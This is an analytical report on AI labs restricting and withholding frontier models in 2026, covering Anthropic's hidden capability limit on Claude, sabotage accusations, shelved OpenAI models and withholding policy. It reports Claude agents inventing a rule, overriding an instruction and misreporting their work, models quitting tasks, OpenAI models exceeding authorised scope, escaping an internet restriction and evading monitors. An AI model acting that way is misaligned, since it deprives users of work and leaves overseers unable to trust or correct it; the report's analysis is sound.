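Publishing the policy had also alerted the rivals most likely to study a system card. A rich lab could give Fable problems the lab had already solved and compare its answers with those of other models. The lab might still misjudge the result because it had never seen Fable's best work on such problems, but a student or a small research group would be even less likely to notice that Fable's help was limited.

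Anthropic's other reason was that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. A technical limit would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms", who would ignore a written rule. This is a reason to enforce the terms, but again not a reason to hide the enforcement. Anthropic told users when it blocked distillation, which also breaks the terms.

Secrecy also makes it harder for honest customers to comply. Will Brown, research lead at the open-source AI start-up Prime Intellect, told *Wired* that developers would not have known whether they were breaking the rules (*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

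### Objections to the restriction

Some critics would have objected even if Anthropic had announced every blocked request. Jeremy Howard, who wrote about the GPT-2 dispute in 2019, said that Anthropic had chosen "the opposite of the safe path" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic could still use its best model for its own research while denying that help to others, so Howard argued that AI would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew.

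He was right that the safeguard did nothing to slow Anthropic down. A larger lead could still make the race safer if Anthropic used the extra time for caution, much as Bostrom had argued in 2017. In February, Anthropic had limited its promise to pause to cases where it had a significant lead, so a larger lead would at least remove that excuse for not pausing. But Anthropic did not commit to using its lead this way in the system card's description of the safeguard.

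Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that Claude would become "a bit dumb" about the AI part of research on Alzheimer's disease. This was an exaggeration, because most medical researchers don't build the infrastructure for training huge language models. He argued more seriously that concentrating such capabilities in a few hands slows science.

It is also hard to say where frontier development ends. People who study how to make language models safer often train models, change their training data and write code that runs on many chips, so their requests can look much like those of a company building a competitor. Lambert was particularly concerned about the few people who spread an understanding of AI beyond the leading labs. He thought the policy was more about protecting Anthropic's position than about safety.

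Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it had also damaged the case for AI safety in general. According to Goldman, he wrote that it strengthened the argument that safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Goldman also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch, so it had a strong commercial interest in keeping its lead.

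Mowshowitz defended the aim in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writing that Anthropic had "fully legitimate reasons" not to want others to develop frontier models with Fable or Mythos, even if its motives were partly competitive. This is a reasonable defence of a company's right to choose its customers, but it gives less support to Anthropic's claim that the restriction made AI safer, which depends on whether the developers it slowed were less careful.

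The restriction may have hindered some of the companies Anthropic worried about. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work. This was a prediction, made within days of the launch.

### Objections to the secrecy

Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned AI". AI safety researchers have long worried that a model might pretend to help while working towards some other goal. In this case the company chose the goal rather than the model choosing it, but the user was in much the same position.

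Anthropic had noticed the connection between the hidden safeguard and the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Its system card's discussion of that risk originally included a footnote about the alignment of models with the safeguard. Anthropic removed the footnote after changing the policy.

Users were also paying for help that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of the Opus models. Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning research without telling the user. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

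Anthropic had announced the policy in advance. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reports that the company had left it out of the model's documentation. But users can't tell from a general warning which answers to distrust. Suppose a researcher tries a new training method with Fable's help and the experiment fails. The method may be bad, or Fable may have written poor code because a safeguard misclassified the request. Not knowing which, the researcher could abandon a good idea.

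Hidden mistakes are also harder to correct. When Anthropic blocks a harmless biology question, the biologist can complain and Anthropic can adjust its classifier, but users can't report a false alarm they never see. Brown raised the related concern that companies testing AI models for safety and reliability could publish wrong results about what Claude can do if Anthropic secretly weakened it during their tests.

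Even Mowshowitz called the secrecy "a serious mistake". Defenders could agree with him and still support the restriction, because Anthropic could keep it and tell users about it.

### The reversal of 10–11 June

On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic told *Wired* and *Fortune* that it would make the safeguard visible. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It published a revised system card on 11 June.

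Under the new policy, someone who asks for restricted help in a Claude app gets an answer from the latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time) and a notice saying so. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and gives a reason. Developers can choose to have an Opus model answer automatically instead, and the response then records the switch. Anthropic reports that when it interviewed Mythos 5 about the safeguards, the model's answers favored the new version but still raised some concerns.

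Anthropic kept the restriction and the same examples of forbidden work. It still cited the risk of helping less careful developers and the breach of its terms. The revised section no longer includes the estimate of 0.03% of traffic or the remark that recent models can accelerate their own development. Anthropic now says the safeguard should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

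Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers, which may help explain the tradeoff it had in mind. If people can see when a safeguard catches them, they can search for requests it misses, so the developer may need to block a wider range. Honest researchers then lose access to the stronger model more often, but they know when this happens and can use another tool.

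Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

### Limits trained into Fable 5.2

Anthropic used training to restrict some of Fable 5.2's abilities that could accelerate AI development, according to Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*. Anthropic says in the model's documentation that the changes don't affect ordinary programming, Playtech reports. Infobae reports that Edwin Arbus, who works in communications at Anthropic, said the company had trained Fable 5.2 to stay close to Opus 5.5 in research on language models.

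In June, Anthropic had sold a capable model and secretly weakened it for certain requests. A limit trained into the weights applies to everyone, so Anthropic doesn't have to guess what a user is trying to do. But it also affects people Anthropic has no reason to restrict, such as academics working on AI safety. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, so vetted users presumably get the limit too.

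Users are not told when they run into this limit, because no request is blocked. This is not necessarily deceptive, since a company can honestly sell a product that is worse at some tasks if it describes the product accurately. But few customers read system cards, and those who do still need to know which tasks the training affected and by how much.

One account of the model's testing suggests that the effect was noticeable. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a statement that this version "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". METR considered the early version a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It thought this version probably couldn't automate all of Anthropic's AI research, but was uncertain.

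The account fits what Arbus said, since a model would be stronger at such research before Anthropic trained it to be weaker, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. METR's results can still help in judging safety, because a weaker version should be no more dangerous than the one METR tested, but they are a poor guide to the version customers are getting.

Mowshowitz finds it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model for another reason, to stay below a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company reaches that threshold when its pace of AI progress doubles. Anthropic's best estimate was a 1.88-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When it repeated the calculation 100 times, 32 results were 2 or higher. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not confidently say it was below the threshold.

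He has a good case about the threshold, but the figures are weak evidence of the motive. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, because of the progress it expected from future models. If it had weakened Mythos 5.2 to avoid the threshold, it gained almost nothing. Anthropic also said it did not want to speed up other developers, which explains the limit at least as well.

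### The sabotage accusations of November 2026

In late November, developers began posting that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder who has a contract with Anthropic, said that Claude interfered with AI research at every stage and, when confronted, simply called the interference a mistake. He built a tool called DoNotSabotage to keep AI research away from Claude.

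An artist known as Astropulse, who makes AI models that draw pixel art, compared a model he had built with Claude to one he had built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that the model built with Claude still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the other produced clean images after 4,000. Astropulse said that although the tests passed, Claude had built something different from what it described, ignored his instructions and given the model too few high-resolution examples.

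The comparison shows that Claude did a bad job, but not that it did so deliberately. Although the difference is striking, it comes from one project with each tool. Neon may have chosen a better design, or Claude may have made an early mistake that spoiled the work that followed. If Astropulse was using Fable 5.2, he may also have run into the limits Anthropic had disclosed.

#### The Keeper logs

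Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper, published more detailed evidence. He had asked Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged his company's code. Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' preferences about skin tone and had intentionally sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. Kozloski then posted a timeline of the skin-tone changes, which an engineer had compiled from Claude's work logs, the company's messages and its code history.

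According to Kozloski, Keeper's machine-learning lead said on 20 October to keep every preference about looks unless it made the results less accurate. Claude agreed. Within two hours, one of its helper agents had set ethnicity aside as a "protected trait", and another had done the same with skin tone. Two days later, Claude told an engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. A reviewing agent then said a person should decide, but the agent fixing the code removed the skin-tone preferences anyway. On 19 November, Claude drafted a message saying every preference was included.

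Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who had asked for light skin and blue eyes also lost the preference for blue eyes. It did the same with features that the matching model didn't track, such as freckles.

If the logs are accurate, Claude overrode an instruction and then misreported what it had done. That is a serious failure, whatever one thinks of matching people by skin tone, because Claude could have openly declined. But the logs are poor evidence that Anthropic trained Claude to obstruct AI research, because the code lists Opus 5.5 as co-author, and Arbus says Anthropic did not give that model the training changes it made to Fable 5.2. The loss of the freckles suggests careless programming as well as misplaced principle.

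#### Anthropic's explanation

Arbus said Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He acknowledged the hidden safeguard of June and said some critics were relying on outdated documents about it. El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude "sabotee" trabajos* reports that he distinguished limits on what Fable 5.2 can do from silently sabotaging a user's work.

He attributed much of the behaviour to "overcaution". During a long task, Claude may invent rules for itself and keep following them when they are no longer useful. Arbus said Anthropic had also seen this in its own projects and that it was not specific to machine learning. The company is working on a fix, and in the meantime suggests asking Claude to review its rules and delete those it no longer needs.

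This explanation fits part of the Keeper case well, because one agent invented a restriction and later agents treated it as settled. It does not explain why Claude told people that the preferences were still there. It is also unclear how overcaution would lead Claude to give an image model too few detailed examples. Arbus's denial also concerns Anthropic's intentions, and a developer can train a model to behave in ways the developer did not intend.

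Users have some reason to doubt an early denial from Anthropic. In spring 2026, they complained for weeks that its programming tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then admitted to engineering errors. The episode also gives some support to Anthropic's current account, because it shows that ordinary errors can make Claude worse for many people at once.

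Anthropic's own tests may help explain why users are suspicious. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that the system card shows Mythos 5.2 quitting without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A researcher whose project ended that way could easily take it for sabotage. The percentage alone does not show whether Anthropic's training, overcaution or the design of the tests caused the model to quit.

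#### Why a confession proves little

Some of the accusations rely on Claude's own admissions. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, wrote that asking a model about its behaviour proves nothing, because it will nearly always apologise. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, he said this happens even when the model's original choice was right.

When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model produces text that fits the conversation. It may have access to the earlier messages and code, but it has no reliable record of why it wrote them. If a user angrily asks why it sabotaged the project, a confession fits the conversation well, so it isn't reliable evidence of sabotage. Claude's claim that it made an honest mistake is no more reliable.

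Asking a different model did not solve the problem, because Kozloski told Neon to look for sabotage, and most large programs contain odd choices that a model could describe as sabotage. He could have tested for this by asking Neon the same question about code that people wrote without AI. The logs from October are better evidence than Neon's answer because Claude produced them before anyone accused it.

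A test for sabotage would also have to allow for Fable 5.2's disclosed weakness at AI research, which makes poor results in that field expected. Stronger evidence would be Claude misreporting its work more often on AI research than on equally difficult tasks in other fields. Anthropic has asked affected users for their session identifiers so it can look for such a pattern in its records. Breunig thinks Anthropic has already lost the trust of people at the forefront of AI, and they may want someone else to check.

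## Do labs keep their strongest models for their own use?

When Anthropic limited Claude's help with AI research, Jeremy Howard objected that the company could still use its best model itself. Developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, at least for a while, because they need time to test a model before releasing it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced mathematical results from models they had not released, and OpenAI called off one release after safety tests. Anonymous sources say that many employees at both firms doubt the companies' strongest models can be released safely at all. Neither company has announced a policy of keeping its best models for itself, and OpenAI's chief executive has rejected the idea.

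### From training to release

The internal-external gap is the difference between the best model a developer can use and the best one it offers to others. GPT-4 is a useful baseline. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, according to the model's system card, and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI had therefore had a much stronger model for about three months.

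GPT-4 was unfinished in August 2022, and OpenAI spent much of the seven months before its launch testing and improving it. But the company also wrote at the launch that its staff had been using GPT-4 for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. The delay therefore gave OpenAI some advantage over its customers, even if that was not the purpose.

Lab employees can also use more computing power than most customers. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post, describes a research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. At $40 per million output tokens, the price of the best public models, that would cost about $1,250. Parekh calculates that someone on a $200-a-month consumer plan could get only about 3 million tokens in the same time. This comparison overstates the gap, because a university or company could buy 31 million tokens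 through an API, though only from a public model.

### Proofs from unreleased models

Mathematics gives outsiders an unusual way to judge an unreleased model, because they can check its proofs without access to the model.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that govern how fluids move. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. In late November, mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

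On 20 November, in the week that Anthropic first sold shares to the public, its mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, which dates from 1859. The zeta function is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for large enough values of s, and mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers. It equals zero at every negative even number. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

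Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. He steered the research towards a promising approach, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. He said a printed proof would be far too long for any person to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

The first news reports called the proof unverified. On 21 November, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled, that the code stated the original hypothesis correctly, and that the proof used no unproven assumptions. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independently written programs also checked the reasoning, which makes it unlikely that a bug in one of them hid an error. The non-profit that develops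 Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology verified the work on his own computer.

Computers have verified the proof, but mathematicians don't yet understand it, and Alpöge says he can't follow all of it. The Clay Institute has not accepted it. The institute will consider awarding the prize only after the proof has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

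It is less certain which version of Claude did the work. Alpöge's announcement did not name one, as International Business Times notes in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, and Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg. In *AI employees sound alarm*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) describes it as an unreleased "research" version but gives no source. This is plausible, since Anthropic had said in August that an unreleased Claude had improved a long-standing result related to the hypothesis.

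The proofs don't measure the unreleased models' lead over the public ones. To measure it, someone would have to give a public model the same problem, expert guidance and computing power. A model's lead in mathematics may also be much larger than its lead elsewhere. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

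A lab can evidently withhold a model and still get public credit for the model's discoveries, which may put other researchers at a disadvantage. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. He was still writing when the announcement came, and mathematicians are still checking the draft.

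### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, the company said it had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

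Most of the other details come from a *Wall Street Journal* report. In tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also misreported its actions more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off that Jain mentioned. OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but such a model may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

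These faults differ from the danger that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, and vetting customers would not have fixed them. OpenAI also had little commercial reason to cancel an improved product just before a conference for the people who would have used it.

OpenAI planned to use GPT-6.1 Astra as the basis for further training and for new models in the GPT-6 series, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation.

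*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's safety findings for the new model. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. Because OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6, the new model may still be much better than the shelved one. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's results on the same tests to tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem or accepted a lower standard.

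### What employees told Axios

Mills's report, published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. With that many sources, the debates are very probably real. But worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so the report can't show how common their opinions are.

According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or even impossible to contain, and many employees no longer believe that the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Some of the people Mills spoke to therefore don't go as far as her report's headline, which calls the models too powerful ever to release.

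Companies could also keep future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders might still benefit from products for particular fields, such as science or business, but they could not use the underlying model freely. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety.

The sources described two technical problems. The first is that more capable models get better at cheating during reinforcement learning, a part of training that rewards them for passing tests. This cheating can include getting around safety measures. The second is that the most advanced internal models reportedly hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or write a misleading version of it.

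OpenAI's published findings partly support the second claim. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage without OpenAI's monitors detecting it, but mostly in tests where OpenAI had told it to evade the monitors. Overall, it broke safety and security rules less often than Sol. These findings concern a model that OpenAI has released, so they don't confirm what the sources said about stronger models.

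OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson directly addressed whether many employees thought the strongest models were unsafe to release.

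Recent incidents at OpenAI support Anthropic's point about internal models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models. On 20 September, a research model in training got around a restriction that was meant to keep it off the internet and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

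After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Withholding a model keeps customers from misusing it, but doesn't stop the model from doing harm while the developer trains or uses it. If the employees' main worry is that people can't control the strongest models, keeping those models for internal use wouldn't solve most of the problem. It could make the problem worse if fewer outsiders were able to examine the models.

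### The commercial case for keeping the best model

A developer might also keep its best model to itself because it expects to make more money that way. Alex Kantrowitz makes this argument in *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (Big Technology). One or two labs with a long lead can sell access to their models at a high markup, because customers have no good alternative. When several labs are roughly level, competition lowers the price of access, and most of the profit goes to whoever builds the best products with the models or owns the computing power to run them.

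Kantrowitz thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have a narrow lead and will end up competing on products anyway. A lab in that position may do best to keep its strongest model and build products that competitors cannot match with older technology. For example, it could sell a new model to an accounting software company and charge per token, or it could keep the model, build better accounting software with it, and try to take all of that company's customers.

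He concedes that this may seem unlikely and would probably wipe out the lab's income from API access. A narrow lead also makes the strategy risky, because customers can buy a model that is nearly as good from a rival, and the lab has only a short time to build its products before the rival catches up.

Sam Altman rejected the idea in an interview that Kantrowitz quotes. He said he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands" and called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". His statement does not bind OpenAI, which could still keep a model to itself for safety reasons.

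Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted in April 2026 that soon only the developers would have access to the most powerful models, and everyone else would get smaller, distilled versions. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* notes that he was on the board of Cursor, which bought models from Anthropic and competed with its programming tool, Claude Code, so he knew the problem well but also had a stake in the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released major new models to the public since then, though with restrictions. The unreleased mathematics models would fit his prediction better if the companies never release them.

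#### Complaints from software companies

Some of Anthropic's customers already complain that the company competes with them. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners a few weeks before it launched its design tool, Claude Design, then added so many features that the tool competed directly with their products. Figma withdrew, and Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, left Figma's board.

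Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said at an event that Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications". Quinn Slack, a longtime Anthropic customer who runs the coding start-up Amp, warned that a single winner of the AI race could "push around and stomp their customers".

These complaints show that Anthropic is willing to compete with companies that buy its models, but not that it used a better model than it sold them. A supplier has other advantages, such as running the model at cost and knowing its own release plans. Competing with customers can be lucrative. According to The Information, Claude Code came to earn more than both Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 made developers more suspicious, and some feared that Anthropic would restrict even basic features of AI-powered apps to protect its own products.

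The Decoder compares this with how Microsoft and Google favoured their own applications over their partners', which ended in rulings that both had illegal monopolies. The comparison fits only loosely so far, because those companies dominated their markets, while Kantrowitz expects five to seven labs at the top and a customer who distrusts Anthropic can still go elsewhere.

### What outsiders can check

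Outsiders depend mostly on the developers for information about internal models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (both 2026) each have a section on internal deployment. OpenAI says that for Astra and similar models it introduced stricter isolation, encrypted the saved copies of the model, and monitored everything the model did, including its reasoning. It also required each model to pass an alignment check before employees could use it. Mowshowitz thinks the steps OpenAI took for GPT-6.2 are "not nothing" but does not expect them to be enough when it matters most.

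OpenAI published each of these cards on the day it released the model, after its own staff had been using it. The company may never publish a card for a model it doesn't release.

Independent testers sometimes see a model before the public does. METR examined an early version of Mythos 5.2, and the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, both ran alignment tests on GPT-6 Astra. In the institute's simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unrequested supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other programs rely on. The Next Web reported that Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off.

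OpenAI had found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be right because the tests differed, but OpenAI's summary alone would have given readers a more reassuring picture.

Developers choose which models to submit to these tests. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could help with models that are never released to the public, if they get access to them.

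#### California's rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The law defines catastrophic risks in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

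These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model, but only when they make it available to others. California's government therefore gets some information about internal risks, while customers and rivals aren't told how strong an unreleased model is.

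#### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the market. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10^25 computing operations, or after they learn that it will.

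But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble adds that a model used only for internal processes does not count as being on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A model that only proves theorems would probably fall outside the rules. A model that writes much of the code for a lab's public products is a harder case, because its work might count as essential to them.

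OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which asks developers to tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. That report, too, is due only when the developer puts the model on the market.

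## How can one judge whether withholding was justified?

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves what to withhold, and outsiders have had to judge the decision afterwards. They can ask whether withholding did any good and whether the developer acted consistently with its stated reason. The answers can differ, because a lab may sincerely withhold a harmless model, or withhold a dangerous one mainly to protect its lead.

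### Attackers and defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe start from the fact that the same publication can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to stop them. They look at each group in turn to find out which gains more.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, through their own research or from each other, whether they could apply it, and how much more money and skill they would need. Publication makes the most difference to people who could use the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". Who belongs to this group depends on what the developer publishes. A new idea helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and weights help people who could not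 afford to train the model.

The same considerations apply to defenders, along with three more: how many extra people would work on a defence, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. All of these favour defenders when the flaw is in software. A programmer can often write a repair within weeks, the repair fully solves the problem, and automatic updates deliver it. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

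Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the case of the locks, because it exploits habits such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing in 2020, when people worried mostly about fake text and voices. They thought openness worked best for software flaws, and the main danger from Claude Mythos Preview was that it could find and exploit such flaws. But their reasons for favoring openness hold less well when one model finds thousands of flaws at once and volunteers have to repair many of them.

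### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines an open-weight model's marginal risk as the risk it adds beyond what closed models and older tools already allow. The paper assesses this risk in six steps, for one kind of misuse at a time. One example is an attacker who uses a model to search for software flaws automatically.

1. Name the threat and the people behind it. In this case they range from lone hackers to governments.
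2. Describe the risk without open-weight models. Attackers already had free tools that search for flaws automatically.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies use similar tools themselves, pay outsiders who report flaws, and build several layers of protection.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had successfully used an open-weight model this way.
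5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Defenders can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep getting the best tools and would use them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

In February 2024, they judged the added risk to be low, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could train an open-weight image generator to depict a particular person and many such generators could run on a phone or laptop.

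The finding about software flaws is now out of date. Mythos Preview could build working attacks far more often than earlier models, and the sixth step assumed that this kind of change would not happen. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared the model with software makers to try to preserve the other assumption, that defenders get the best tools.

The method also applies to models available only through an API. After the jailbreak in June 2026, Anthropic defended Claude Fable 5 by saying that weaker models could find the same software flaws, which is an argument about marginal risk.

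Few researchers have carried out the whole analysis. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found that only one was complete. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with what is already available. It adds that a comparison on the day of release is not enough, because people may later fine-tune the model in ways that weaken its safeguards.

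### The case for caution

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) puts more emphasis on the control a developer gives up by publishing weights. It predicts that future models may help people build biological weapons or attack essential services. Users could remove Stable Diffusion's image filter by deleting one line of code, and someone with more skill can train an open-weight model to be more dangerous. The developer can't make users install a safer version.

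Seger and colleagues argue that a developer can get many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways, such as staged release or special access for researchers and auditors. They conclude that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first, but accept that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet that dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks and found no evidence of marginal risk in it, though they stress that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. The two groups disagree mostly about what a developer should do while the evidence is missing. Seger and colleagues favour waiting, because a developer can publish weights later but can't recall them. Kapoor and colleagues agree that release is irreversible, but they see substantial benefits in it, including competition, research and a wider say in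 how models behave. They admit that their six steps don't weigh those benefits against the risks or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out the wider benefits, so neither method can show by itself that withholding was justified.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject part of the reasoning behind marginal risk. They think researchers should ask what the whole field ought to do, and disregard the arguments that a paper adds little to existing work or that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Suppose ten labs each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last. Each can truthfully say that its own model added little, yet together they have made a dangerous capability available to everyone. But if nine labs have already released similar models, the tenth protects almost nobody by withholding its own, and it deprives its users of the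 model. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is therefore the better guide when setting a rule for all labs, but marginal risk is better for one lab's decision.

An open-weight model can also make closed models less safe. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of open models to generate strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. A developer that compares its open-weight model only with what closed models currently allow would miss this risk.

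### How much time did withholding gain?

Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that people disagree about these decisions partly because they disagree about whether withholding works. Past cases provide some evidence, because one can measure the replication lag, the time from the announcement of a withheld system until others can obtain a comparable one.

| Withheld system | Announced | First comparable system | Lag | What counts as comparable |
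|---|---|---|---|---|
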